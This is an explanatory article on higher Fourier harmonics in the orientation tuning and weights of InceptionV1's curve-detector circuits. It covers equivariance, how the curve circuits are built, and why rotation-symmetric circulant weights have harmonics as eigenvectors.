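# Higher-order Fourier structure in neural network circuits for orientation and rotational symmetry

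## Orientation, rotational symmetry and Fourier harmonics

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, have found units inside these networks that respond to simple shapes at a particular angle, such as a curve bulging towards the upper left or a nearly vertical line. Because angles repeat after a full turn, researchers usually describe these responses with a Fourier series. It splits a quantity that varies around a circle into harmonics, which are parts that repeat once, twice, three times and so on in a full turn.

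*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, June 2026) reported that the response of the much-studied classifier InceptionV1 to a rotating curve lies in a single low-dimensional subspace and contains second and third harmonics of the curve's orientation as well as the first. The paper directly measured activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an image. It did not directly measure the weights that produce those numbers or how later layers use them.

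### InceptionV1 and its circuits

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described the network as GoogLeNet, an entry to that year's ImageNet challenge. The task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. Seven copies with averaged outputs won the classification contest. The correct label was missing from their top five for 6.67% of images, against 10.07% for one copy with one crop of each image. The network is long obsolete as a classifier, but interpretability researchers still use it because people have spent thousands of hours studying its individual neurons, so new findings can be checked against earlier work. Its training objective rewarded only correct labels and included no term for curves or rotation.

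The network has 22 layers with trainable parameters. Its input is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. Every convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids and outputs a new one, with one grid per channel. Layer 3b, for example, outputs 480 channels, each a grid of 28 × 28 numbers. This layer is called mixed3b in the circuits literature, and the one before it mixed3a. Each number in a grid is the activation of that channel at that position. A channel applies the same weights at every position, so people usually call the whole channel a neuron.

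Write $x_a(p)$ for the activation of channel $a$ at position $p$ in one layer. A neuron $b$ in the next layer then computes

$$y_b(p) = \max\Big(0,\; c_b + \sum_a \sum_{\delta} W_{a\to b}(\delta)\, x_a(p+\delta)\Big).$$

Here $\delta$ runs over the positions in a small window around $p$, and $c_b$ is a constant. In a 5 × 5 convolution, the weights $W_{a\to b}$ are 25 numbers, which one can display as a small image. Activity of $a$ at a given position raises $b$ if the weight there is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The outer $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Szegedy and colleagues put one after every convolution.

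Layers 3a and 3b are Inception modules, which gave the network its later name. Each runs convolutions with windows of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 side by side, adds a branch that takes maxima over small neighbourhoods, and stacks the results; in 3b that makes 128 + 192 + 96 + 64 = 480 channels. To save computation, a 1 × 1 convolution reduces the 256 channels from 3a to 32 before the 5 × 5 convolution in 3b. Two sets of weights, with a ReLU between them, therefore connect neurons in 3a to neurons in that branch of 3b, so no single weight joins a pair of them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, multiply the two sets together and treat the product as one weight, and they acknowledge that this ignores the ReLU. The resulting pictures are so clean that the approximation is easy to forget.

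Most of the field's vocabulary comes from the same essay. A *direction* is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, with a single neuron as the simplest case. A *feature* is a number that depends on the input, in practice usually the activation along some direction. A *family* is a set of features in one layer that respond to small variations of the same thing. The standard example is the curve neurons of 3b, each of which has its own preferred orientation (the one that excites it most). A *circuit* is a set of features and the weights that connect them, studied as one computation. A feature does not have to be a single neuron, which matters for harmonics because a harmonic may be easy to find along some direction but hard to see in any one neuron.

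### What happens when the picture turns

The orientation θ of a curve or line is its angle in the image, from 0° to 360°. A layer is *equivariant* to rotation if rotating the input changes the layer's activations in a predictable way. In symbols, $f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$, where $x$ is the image, $f$ is the map from images to activations and $g$ is a rotation.

The two $g$'s in that equation do different things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, explain the difference using ten curve neurons whose preferred orientations cover the full circle. Suppose they are evenly spaced, 36° apart. The $g$ on the left rotates the image by 36° around some position, while the $g$ on the right shifts the list of ten activations by one place, so that each neuron takes on the activation its neighbour had. The equation holds only approximately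 in InceptionV1, because a square pixel grid allows exact rotations only in steps of 90°, training never enforced the symmetry, and some families of neurons are missing rotated copies.

*Invariance* is the special case in which the right-hand side does not change: $f(g\cdot x) = f(x)$. A neuron that detects small circles is an example. Olah and colleagues trace such neurons back to curve neurons at many orientations. Rotating the image shifts activity among these inputs but leaves the circle neuron's response roughly unchanged. Invariance is always relative to some transformation. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Curve Detectors* that a single curve neuron's response falls as a curve rotates away from the neuron's preferred orientation, but changes little with the curve's brightness, texture or colour.

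The shapes themselves also have symmetries. An arc looks the same only after a turn of 360°, but a thin straight line looks the same after 180°, so any neuron, whatever its weights, responds identically to a line at θ and at θ + 180°. Turning an edge between a dark side and a light side by 180° swaps the sides. Olah and colleagues nevertheless list edge detectors along with line detectors among the families that wrap around at 180°, and they mention hatch-texture detectors that wrap at 90°. If an edge detector wraps at 180°, the network has discarded the difference between the two sides, since the image itself lacks that symmetry. A response that repeats every 180° can therefore come from the symmetry of the stimulus or from the network discarding the difference that a half turn makes, and only the second is possible when the stimulus is a curve.

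### The Fourier series of a response

Show the network the same curve at many orientations, record the activation of one neuron each time, and plot the activation against θ. The result, $f(\theta)$, is the neuron's *tuning curve*. It is periodic, since 360° is the same as 0°, and any reasonably well-behaved periodic function has a Fourier series

$$f(\theta) = a_0 + \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\big(a_n\cos n\theta + b_n\sin n\theta\big).$$

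The coefficient $a_n$ is twice the average of $f(\theta)\cos n\theta$ over a full turn, and $b_n$ is twice the average of $f(\theta)\sin n\theta$. Every part of $f$ that does not repeat $n$ times per turn averages out to zero. The two terms with the same $n$ together form **harmonic n**. Their sum is a single wave $A_n\cos(n\theta-\varphi_n)$ with $A_n^2 = a_n^2+b_n^2$, which has $n$ equal peaks around the circle. Higher harmonics are those with $n$ of 2 or more.

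The same averaging property makes the variances of the harmonics add up. Over a full turn the variance of $f$ is $\tfrac12\sum_n A_n^2$, and the **harmonic spectrum** is the list of shares

$$s_n = \frac{A_n^2}{\sum_{m\ge 1}A_m^2}.$$

For example, the tuning curve $f(\theta)=\cos\theta+0.5\cos 2\theta$ peaks at 1.5 at 0°, falls to −0.75 at 120° and 240°, and rises slightly to −0.5 at 180°. Harmonic 1 contributes a variance of 1/2 and harmonic 2 contributes 0.25/2 = 1/8, so their shares of the total, 5/8, are 80% and 20%. Halving the amplitude quarters the variance, so a second harmonic with a 20% share affects the tuning curve more visibly than the percentage suggests.

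Adding a constant to $f$ or multiplying $f$ by a constant does not change the spectrum. This is convenient because papers use different units. For example, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) plots responses in standard deviations. Shifting the whole curve around the circle changes only the phases $\varphi_n$, so in a perfectly equivariant family every neuron has the same spectrum, whatever its preferred orientation.

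The spectrum does not determine the shape of a tuning curve, which also depends on the phases of the harmonics. The function $\cos\theta-0.5\cos 2\theta$ also has shares of 80% and 20%, but instead of one sharp peak it has a broad top with two humps, at 60° and 300°, and a sharp trough at 180°.

A response's rotational symmetry determines which harmonics it can contain. Adding 180° to θ adds $n\cdot180°$ to $n\theta$. This is a whole number of turns when $n$ is even, so harmonic $n$ does not change, but it leaves an extra half turn when $n$ is odd, so harmonic $n$ changes sign. A response therefore repeats every 180° exactly when it contains only even harmonics, as does any neuron's tuning curve for a rotating straight line. Similarly, $n\cdot120°$ is a whole number of turns exactly when 3 divides $n$, so a response with only harmonics 3, 6, 9 and so on repeats every 120°. The hatch-texture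 detectors have a period of 90°, so they would have only harmonics that are multiples of four.

A response can contain harmonic 2 without repeating every 180°. The example above has a second harmonic, but its value is 1.5 at 0° and −0.5 at 180°. Its even part does repeat, and can be extracted by averaging the response with its half-turned copy, $\tfrac12[f(\theta)+f(\theta+180°)]$, which here gives $0.5\cos2\theta$. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, call the harmonics symmetries that the model has learned, and describe the second as active for curves that are the same when flipped around. This is a little loose, because a curve and its half-turned copy are different pictures, and only the second-harmonic component of the response has the same value for both, while the full response differs.

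All of this carries over from one neuron to many. Let $m(\theta)$ be the vector of activations of a whole group of neurons, or of the part of their activity that lies in some subspace. As θ runs from 0° to 360°, $m(\theta)$ traces a closed path in activation space, the *curve manifold*, and its Fourier series has vectors for coefficients:

$$m(\theta) = m_0+\sum_n\big(u_n\cos n\theta+v_n\sin n\theta\big).$$

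Harmonic $n$ normally lies in the plane spanned by $u_n$ and $v_n$, where it traces a loop $n$ times per full turn of the stimulus. Its share of the variance is $\|u_n\|^2+\|v_n\|^2$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all harmonics. The shares add up to 100% even if the planes of different harmonics are not at right angles, because averaging over θ already separates the harmonics. Fel and colleagues calculated a spectrum of this kind for a group of directions, not for single neurons.

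A Fourier series can reproduce practically any response on the circle, so the presence of higher harmonics is not a discovery in itself, as Fel and colleagues note in an appendix. Noise has higher harmonics, and a tuning curve with a single narrow bump has a great many. Interpreting a spectrum requires looking at the size of each harmonic's share and comparing the spectrum with what noise, or a simpler account of the response, would have produced.

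### Two other meanings of the same words

In vision research, "frequency" more often means *spatial frequency*, which is how quickly brightness alternates across an image, measured in cycles per pixel or per image width. Fine stripes have a high spatial frequency and a blurred background has a low one. The harmonics of θ instead count repetitions per turn of the stimulus, and both can apply to the same neuron. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in layer 3a that respond to a finely textured region on one side of a boundary and a smooth region on the other. Each also has a preferred orientation, and together they span 360°. One could therefore compute the harmonic spectrum of such a neuron's tuning curve, which would be separate from the spatial frequency of the stripes in the test image.

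The other clash is with *higher-order Fourier analysis*, a branch of mathematics that grew out of Timothy Gowers's work on arithmetic progressions around 2000. Its central tools, the Gowers norms, measure how closely a function resembles a wave whose phase is a polynomial, and "order" means the degree of that polynomial. Ordinary Fourier analysis uses waves like $e^{2\pi i\alpha x}$, and the next order adds waves like $e^{2\pi i\alpha x^2}$. In this sense, $\cos n\theta$ is first-order for every $n$, because the phase $n\theta$ is linear in θ. Interpretability researchers who write of "higher-order Fourier modes" in a curve response mean modes with $n \geq 2$, and they do not use the Gowers norms.

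### Activations, weights and use

"The network has Fourier structure" can mean three things, and the evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

Higher-order Fourier structure can mean that **activations contain harmonics**, with a sizeable share of the response to a rotating stimulus at $n\ge2$. One can check this without knowing the weights by showing the network the stimulus at many orientations and recording its response.

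It can mean that **weights are organised by harmonics**, so that the connections between two layers become simpler when rewritten in terms of harmonics. For example, harmonic 2 in one layer might feed mainly into harmonic 2 of the next. The activations alone cannot establish this, because the ReLU can introduce new harmonics regardless of the weights. A weighted sum of responses contains only harmonics that at least one of them already has, but cutting off the negative half of a pure $\cos\theta$ leaves a curve with a second harmonic. Symmetry in what a network computes does not determine how its parts are arranged either. Bökman and Kahl show in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* that a network can be equivariant as a whole without every layer being equivariant, although they conjecture that convolutional networks trained to be equivariant will be equivariant layer by layer.

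It can also mean that **later layers use the harmonics**. Suppose a later neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations, with weight vector $w$. Its input from harmonic $n$ is $(w\cdot u_n)\cos n\theta+(w\cdot v_n)\sin n\theta$. If $w$ is perpendicular to both $u_n$ and $v_n$, the neuron receives none of that harmonic, however large the harmonic's share of the variance. Even a harmonic that the neuron does receive may not affect the network's final label. Testing whether it has an effect requires removing the harmonic from the activations, leaving everything else in place, and checking whether anything downstream changes.

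## How InceptionV1's weights build curve detectors

Researchers described InceptionV1's response to curves neuron by neuron several years before anyone described it in terms of harmonics. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues measured how ten neurons in layer 3b respond to curves. A year later, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the weights behind those responses and built a working copy of the detectors by hand.

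### Do the neurons really respond to curves?

InceptionV1's training did not guarantee that a single neuron would correspond to anything a person could name. A neuron that fires at curves might also be responding to something that often appears with them. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 (channel 379 of layer 3b) show clocks, so it could in principle be a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues did most of their manual work on this neuron and measured the tuning of the whole family of curve detectors.

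An optimiser first adjusted the pixels of an image until the neuron fired as strongly as possible. It produced curves every time, even when an extra term rewarded varied results. This is causal evidence, since the optimiser adds something to the image only if it raises the activation. But it concerns only the most extreme images, and a neuron could behave quite differently at ordinary levels of activity.

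On ImageNet photographs, 3b:379 activates in only 11% of cases, and its pre-ReLU input averages about −200. It responds most strongly to curves close to its preferred orientation, and weakly to curves that are too flat or turned slightly away. The pre-ReLU input is near zero mostly for straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45° off. It is most negative for curves turned further than that.

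Cammarata also labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves near the preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45° off, and images with no curve. The sample had a fixed number of photographs from each band of activation, and the labels separated cleanly along the bands. But strong activations are very rare, so when each band is weighted by its true frequency, most of the images he labelled as curves fall where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this partly to labelling errors and partly to the rarity of clear curves, so they published no precision-recall curve.

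The researchers preferred to weight each activation by its size as well as its frequency. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of neuron 3b:379, which is less than the article's confident conclusions might suggest. At least some of the remainder are curves that Cammarata missed. When the researchers multiplied each activation in 3a by its weight into 3b:379 and turned the result into a picture, faint arcs appeared in photographs he had labelled as having no curves. The photographs alone would not settle the matter, but images in which the experimenters controlled the curve provide stronger evidence.

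### Tuning to orientation and radius

To compare the neurons, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that excite one of them and recorded the responses of the whole family. Each neuron's tuning curve is a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred orientation, and as the photograph rotates, a neighbouring neuron starts firing when one stops.

The sorted photographs give a rough idea of how wide these bumps are. If the input to 3b:379 reaches zero about 45° from its preferred orientation, its tuning curve after the ReLU is about 90° wide at the base. Ten bumps of that width, spaced evenly at 36°, would overlap enough for two or three neurons to respond to any curve. The real spacing is less regular, which is easiest to see in a *radial tuning curve*. This plot wraps the tuning curves around a circle, with orientation as the angle and activation as the distance from the centre, so a family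 of ten neurons looks like a flower with ten petals.

The curves in photographs don't come with measured orientations or radii, so the researchers also drew their own curves, varying orientation and curvature, and plotted each neuron's responses as a heatmap over both variables. This is a standard method in visual neuroscience. Some drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average for the photographs in the dataset. According to Olah and colleagues, the neurons respond most strongly to radii of around 60 pixels, but they also respond to a wide range of others.

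The region of strong response in the heatmap is a triangle because a neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. Cammarata and colleagues explain that a tight arc turns more than a gentle one, so it contains more curve orientations. A straight line contains none, and a full circle contains all of them. A neuron's tuning width therefore depends on the radius of the test curve. Any harmonic spectrum for these neurons also depends on the radius, because wide and narrow bumps have different Fourier series.

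The triangular tuning curves are also jagged. Changes in orientation or curvature that are barely visible to a person sometimes move the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers call the detectors fragile for this reason, and they found the same problem as early as the network's second layer. This complicates harmonic analysis, because jagged variation along θ adds to the higher harmonics.

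A curve detector's response depends on the shape of a drawn curve and changes little when the curve is recoloured or filled in. A straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius, gets a partial response within a narrow band of orientations. An angle made of two straight lines gets a response whenever either line runs along the tangent of the preferred curve, and the strongest response when the whole angle looks most like that curve. To test whether the neurons respond only to the tangent, the researchers drew a series of shapes that gradually change from a sharp angle to a smooth arc. The peak response rose at every step, so roundness also contributes.

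The neurons also respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour and when short lines stick out from it at right angles. The researchers call the second preference *combing* and offer several explanations, but none is clearly the best. Important curves in photographs may tend to have perpendicular lines, as wheels have spokes and clock rims have markings. Combing might also help detect fur, or it might be a side effect of how the weights implement contrast.

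### From edges to early curves

InceptionV1's first five layers have 1,056 neurons, and the fifth layer, 3b, contains curve detectors. The circuit leading to them combines short edges into lines, and lines into arcs.

The first layer, conv2d0, consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and *Gabor filters*. A Gabor filter has stripes of positive and negative weights, so it responds to an edge or a fine grating at one orientation. These filters are messier in InceptionV1 than in later networks, probably because little of the training signal reached the first layer. They nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights, so that each filter is the negative of the other.

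The second layer, conv2d1, uses windows of 1 × 1, so it can only recombine neurons at the same position. Some of its neurons, known as complex Gabor detectors, put positive weights on both members of such a pair. Suppose that one filter computes $x$ before its ReLU and the other computes $-x$. With equal weights, their outputs add up to

$$\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)=|x|,$$

which is the same whichever side of the edge is dark. A half turn changes $x$ into $-x$ but leaves $|x|$ alone, which is how an edge family can come to repeat every 180°. Real complex Gabor detectors are only approximately this symmetric, and they also combine filters at slightly different orientations.

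In the third layer, conv2d2, 3 × 3 windows join edges at neighbouring positions into longer shapes. About a quarter of its neurons are line detectors, which respond more strongly to a single long line than to a patch of stripes. The first small curve detectors also appear here, built from short edge segments at gradually changing angles. Some of them respond most to several nested arcs of increasing radius, and Cammarata and colleagues believe these help later detectors respond to curves of many radii. Others respond to a line with short perpendicular lines along it, and probably contribute to combing.

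The fourth layer, 3a, combines these lines and small arcs into what Cammarata and colleagues call early curve detectors. These resemble the detectors in 3b but have a flaw the group calls an *echo*. Each early curve detector responds strongly around its preferred orientation and weakly about 180° away. Echoes also appear in the small curve detectors in conv2d2, but not in the ten neurons in 3b.

### The weights into a curve detector

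At each of these steps, a neuron that detects a simple shape has positive weights to a neuron that detects a larger shape at the positions where the simple shape would lie along the larger one.

A neuron in 3b that prefers an arch, a curve bulging upwards, should be excited by line detectors that match the slope of each part of the arch. The top of an arch is nearly horizontal, so a horizontal-line detector should excite the neuron when it fires at the top centre of the window. The left side rises to the right, so a detector for lines with that slope should excite the neuron when it fires on the left of the window, and a detector for the mirror-image slope should do so on the right.

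Early curve detectors supply more evidence of curvature, because each already responds to some bending. Olah and colleagues show the 5 × 5 weights from one early curve detector to a 3b detector with the same preferred orientation. The large positive weights form an arc with the shape of the preferred curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The 3b neuron therefore adds up evidence for a small curve of the right orientation at every point along a larger one. When the two preferred orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arc that the early detector fits better, as expected given that the tangent of an arc changes along its length.

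Early curve detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. These weights help because a line detector responds equally to the nearly horizontal stretch of an arch and that of a cup, which is an arch turned by 180°. Negative weights from early cup detectors lower an arch detector's input when the curve is a cup.

Negative weights can also remove the echoes. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose that an early arch detector responds with 1 to an arch and 0.2 to a cup, and that an early cup detector does the reverse. Let a 3b neuron take the arch detector with weight 1 and the cup detector with weight −0.5. An arch then gives it an input of 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, and a cup gives 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which the ReLU replaces with zero. This removes the echo and reduces the response to the arch by only a tenth. Any negative weight with a magnitude of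 at least 0.2 would remove the echo in this example. The example is consistent with the strongly negative inputs that 3b:379 receives from curves facing the wrong way.

This pattern repeats across the family, with the weights rotating to match each neuron's preferred orientation. The neurons also receive a long tail of smaller weights from other features, and Olah and colleagues say they do not know what many of these do. They saw no sign in those weights of a second, unrelated cause of firing, but this does not rule one out.

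### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

An explanation based on looking at a network's weights can be persuasive and still miss an essential step, so the researchers tested theirs by trying to build curve detectors from it alone. Chris Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, from edge filters to curve detectors, without any training. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 talk, he calls the result a clean-room reimplementation, a software engineering term for rewriting a program without copying its code. Cammarata then extended the network for *Curve Circuits*, which calls it an "artificial artificial neural network".

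The hand-written network has around 50,000 parameters, so a program set them instead of a person choosing each one. The program could use the fact that neurons within a family have roughly the same weights, only rotated, which reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50.

The group showed the same drawn curves to the hand-written artificial neurons and to InceptionV1's natural ones. The artificial neurons' responses approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they lacked the natural detectors' robustness to colour and texture. This fits the same work's finding that InceptionV1's shape neurons receive more input from texture and colour neurons with each successive layer. The artificial neurons capture the geometry of curve detection, but much of what makes the natural ones work on photographs probably lies in other connections.

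The reconstruction is good evidence that the inferred algorithm is *sufficient*, because lines along the arc, early curves along the arc and inhibition from opposite curves produce neurons with the right sort of tuning. It is less direct evidence that InceptionV1 computes its curve responses this way, since quite different weights could produce similar tuning. The main evidence for that comes from inspecting the trained weights. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, and together they make a much better case than interpretability research usually offers for a circuit of this size.

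### What the neuron-level account leaves out

Cammarata and colleagues write that the ten neurons together span all orientations, but their radial tuning curve for 3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They explain this partly by noting that 3b also contains *double curve detectors*, which are not among the ten. These neurons respond to curves at two orientations and help fill the gaps. Fel and colleagues also describe the original neurons as covering orientation only coarsely, and sparse autoencoders have since found additional curve features at orientations in between.

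The double curve detectors point to a selection problem. The ten neurons were chosen because they looked like clean curve detectors, so it is not very surprising that they passed tests of whether they were. A neuron that carries some information about curves along with something unrelated would not have been chosen. Such *polysemantic* neurons are common elsewhere in the network. The standard example, neuron 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues consider polysemantic neurons a major obstacle to reading circuits, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. In the 2020 slides, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. In the early layers the share was about 80%, so even there about a fifth of the neurons remained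 unexplained, and any of those could contribute to the layer's response to a rotating curve.

The account also has less detail on how later layers use the curve detectors than on how earlier layers build them. Olah and colleagues report that the neurons with large weights from curve detectors detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and that the weights connect them in the expected way. In the next layer, 4a, neurons start to respond to objects as well as shapes. For example, photographs of the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle excite neuron 4a:406, although it looks at first like a detector for upward-facing curves with confusing responses at two other angles. The weights make it plausible that later neurons depend on curves, but removing a neuron and checking the output is a more direct test. In an example from another circuit in Olah's slides, deleting a detector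 for right-facing heads and necks led the network to misclassify animals that face right.

The researchers plotted tuning curves as bumps and described weights as arcs, without splitting either into Fourier components. But the tuning curves they published must contain higher harmonics, because a constant plus a first harmonic can equal zero at no more than two orientations, while a neuron with a 90° bump stays at zero over about three-quarters of the circle. Echoes also affect the spectrum. A copy of a bump at a fifth of its height, half a turn away, multiplies the amplitude of every even harmonic by 1.2 and of every odd harmonic by 0.8. These points concern activations, so they leave open whether harmonics are a useful way to describe the weights or merely what one gets from the Fourier series of ten overlapping bumps.

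## Rotational symmetry in the weights and what it implies for harmonics

If the weights between two families of neurons depend only on how far apart the neurons' preferred orientations are, then harmonics describe those weights exactly. This is a mathematical result that has little to do with vision. InceptionV1 roughly meets the condition in several places, so some harmonic structure in its weights follows from the condition alone. It is harder to determine whether the weights have any harmonic structure beyond that.

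### Families of rotated neurons and their weights

In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues catalogue neurons in InceptionV1 that are transformed copies of one another. Rotated copies are most common in the early layers. Deeper in the network, left-right mirror pairs largely replace them, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right. Other families vary in size or hue. Colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, vary in both hue and orientation. These two variations overlap because swapping the hues has the same effect as rotating the detector by 180°.

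The weights follow the same pattern. Let $T$ replace every neuron with its copy at some fixed angle further round the circle. Olah and colleagues find that, approximately,

$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}.$$

If a curve detector in 3a excites one in 3b, for example, the detectors for the same curves rotated by 90° have nearly the same connection, with the 5 × 5 grid of weights also rotated by 90°. Designers of rotation-equivariant networks build in this symmetry, but InceptionV1 learned it approximately just from training on photographs.

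*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a simple case in which the inputs have no preferred orientation but the outputs do. The fifteen detectors in 3a get most of their input from the same two groups of neurons in conv2d2, one for fine textures and one for coarse. The researchers confirmed this with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by a few reusable patterns. When they tested both groups on synthetic textures, the responses depended on how fine the texture was but hardly at all on its angle. On one side of its window, each detector has positive weights from the fine group and negative weights from the coarse group, and on the other side the signs are reversed. This arrangement rotates from one detector to the next, which gives each its orientation.

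There are exceptions, such as the neuron conv2d2:181, which already has some spatial structure, although it seems to contribute mostly as another fine-texture detector. But the researchers also found the family in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always about 30% of the way through the network, so it is unlikely to be specific to one training run.

The same kind of circuit can also work in reverse, combining oriented inputs into an output that does not depend on orientation. Olah and colleagues show colour-contrast detectors combining into a neuron that responds to one colour surrounded by another, and the weights look like those of the high-low frequency detectors with inputs and outputs swapped. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) gives related evidence for a circle-like unit in a trained network. The researchers pruned the network to the weights that preserved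 the unit's response to chosen images. Arcs at different rotations depended on distinct sets of weights, while arcs of different sizes at the same rotation shared one set. The unit's rotation invariance therefore comes from combining many oriented parts.

When both families have preferred orientations, the weights depend on the relation between the two neurons. Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early and four late curve detectors, spaced 90° apart, where matching orientations excite and opposite ones inhibit. They also show two families of neurons tuned to hue, where the same hue excites, a slightly different hue inhibits, and a very different hue has almost no effect. They chose both examples for their clean weights, and the curve detectors also for their even spacing, so the examples are little evidence of how common the pattern is.

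### Why symmetric weights have harmonics as eigenvectors

Suppose two consecutive layers each have $N$ neurons with preferred orientations $\varphi_k = k\cdot 360°/N$, and ignore position in the image for now. If the weight from neuron $k$ to neuron $j$ depends only on the difference in their preferred orientations, then $W_{jk}=w(\varphi_j-\varphi_k)$. This makes $W$ a *circulant* matrix, in which each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

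Now suppose the activity of the first family follows the $n$th harmonic around the circle, so that neuron $k$ has activation $\cos n\varphi_k$. Writing $d$ for the difference $\varphi_j-\varphi_k$, the input to neuron $j$ is

$$\sum_k w(\varphi_j-\varphi_k)\cos n\varphi_k=\sum_d w(d)\cos\big(n(\varphi_j-d)\big)=g_n\cos n\varphi_j,\qquad g_n=\sum_d w(d)\cos nd.$$

The output is the same harmonic multiplied by a number $g_n$, called its *gain*. The harmonics are therefore eigenvectors of the matrix, and the gains are its eigenvalues. The last step assumes that $w(d)=w(-d)$, so that clockwise and anticlockwise neighbours have equal weights. Without this assumption, the output is still harmonic $n$, but shifted around the circle.

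The converse also holds. *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020) states that a matrix is circulant exactly when the discrete Fourier transform diagonalises it, and that its eigenvalues are the Fourier transform of its defining vector. Olah and colleagues mention a more general form of this result in a footnote about designed networks, but do not calculate gains for InceptionV1.

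The calculation for patterns across a family also applies to tuning curves. If every neuron in the first family has the same tuning curve shifted to its own preferred orientation, the weights multiply the $n$th harmonic of that tuning curve by $g_n$. A small family can separate only a limited number of harmonics. Across eight neurons, harmonic 5 produces the same pattern as harmonic 3 running in the opposite direction, so the two must have the same gain, and only the gains for $n=0$ to 4 are independent.

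Here is a made-up example with eight neurons in each layer, 45° apart. A neuron has a weight of 1 from the neuron with its own orientation, 0.5 from each neighbour at 45°, −0.5 from the opposite neuron, and 0 from the rest. Then

$$g_n = 1+\cos(45°n)-0.5\cos(180°n).$$

| Harmonic | Same orientation | Two neighbours | Opposite orientation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 2.21 |
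| 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Inhibition from the opposite orientation adds 0.5 to the gain of every odd harmonic and subtracts 0.5 from the gain of every even one. Odd harmonics change sign over half a turn, so subtracting the opposite neuron's activity reinforces them, while it weakens even harmonics, which keep the same sign.

The effect on a spectrum can be large because variance depends on the square of the gain. If the first family's tuning curves have 80% of their variance in harmonic 1 and 20% in harmonic 2, the input to the second family has about 98.7% in harmonic 1 and 1.3% in harmonic 2. The ReLU then changes the spectrum again. If a neuron's input is a pure first harmonic, cutting off the negative half puts about 15% of the output's variance in harmonic 2.

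The same arithmetic describes how negative weights remove the echoes of early curve detectors. An echo at a fifth of the main bump's height multiplies even harmonics by 1.2 and odd ones by 0.8. A weight of −0.2 from the opposite neuron, alongside a weight of 1 from the matching one, multiplies even harmonics by 0.8 and odd ones by 1.2. All harmonics therefore end up at 0.96 of their original size, which restores the tuning curve's shape without the echo. This is the same sum as the neuron-by-neuron calculation, written in a different basis, so it can't be evidence that the network is working with harmonics.

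### What the gains add to the symmetry

Weights that depend only on the difference in orientation are diagonal in harmonics. Finding that a matrix of weights between two families becomes diagonal after a Fourier transform therefore only confirms the symmetry. Evidence that harmonics organise the weights in any further sense has to come from the pattern of gains across harmonics.

How useful the Fourier description is depends on the gains. If each neuron connects only to the one with the same orientation, with a weight of 1, every gain is 1. The matrix is then diagonal in harmonics, but it is also diagonal in neurons, so the Fourier description adds nothing. If instead $w(d)=\cos d$, a family of eight neurons has a gain of 4 for harmonic 1 and zero for all the others. Saying that the weights pass on only the first harmonic is then much simpler than listing 64 connections.

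The worked example falls in between, with harmonic 1 accounting for 83% of the total squared gain once the constant part is removed. This need not reflect a preference for a harmonic, because broad excitation produces something similar. Without the inhibition, the gains in the example would be 2, 1.71, 1, 0.29 and 0. Gain should fall as $n$ rises if each neuron simply collects input from others with similar orientations.

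The hue circuit probably has the opposite tendency. Suppose there are eight evenly spaced hues, with a weight of 1 from the same hue and −0.25 from each neighbour. The gains for harmonics 0 to 4 are then 0.5, 0.65, 1, 1.35 and 1.5, so these weights favour high harmonics and sharpen the tuning. Both matrices are circulant, so the symmetry alone does not determine whether the gains rise or fall with harmonic number.

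Vilimelis Aceituno, Dall'Osto and colleagues (2024) derive the gains for an insect circuit from a separate principle and compare the result with real wiring. *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* models a ring of eight neurons that tracks which way the insect is facing. Since no direction should be special, the weight matrix has to be circulant. The neurons feed back into one another, so a harmonic can persist only if its gain is exactly 1. An unused harmonic can still pass on noise, so its best gain is zero. With only one harmonic in use, the weights follow a cosine. The researchers report strong agreement with the wiring of locusts and fruit flies, although they note that the fly's activity forms a narrower bump than a pure sinusoid.

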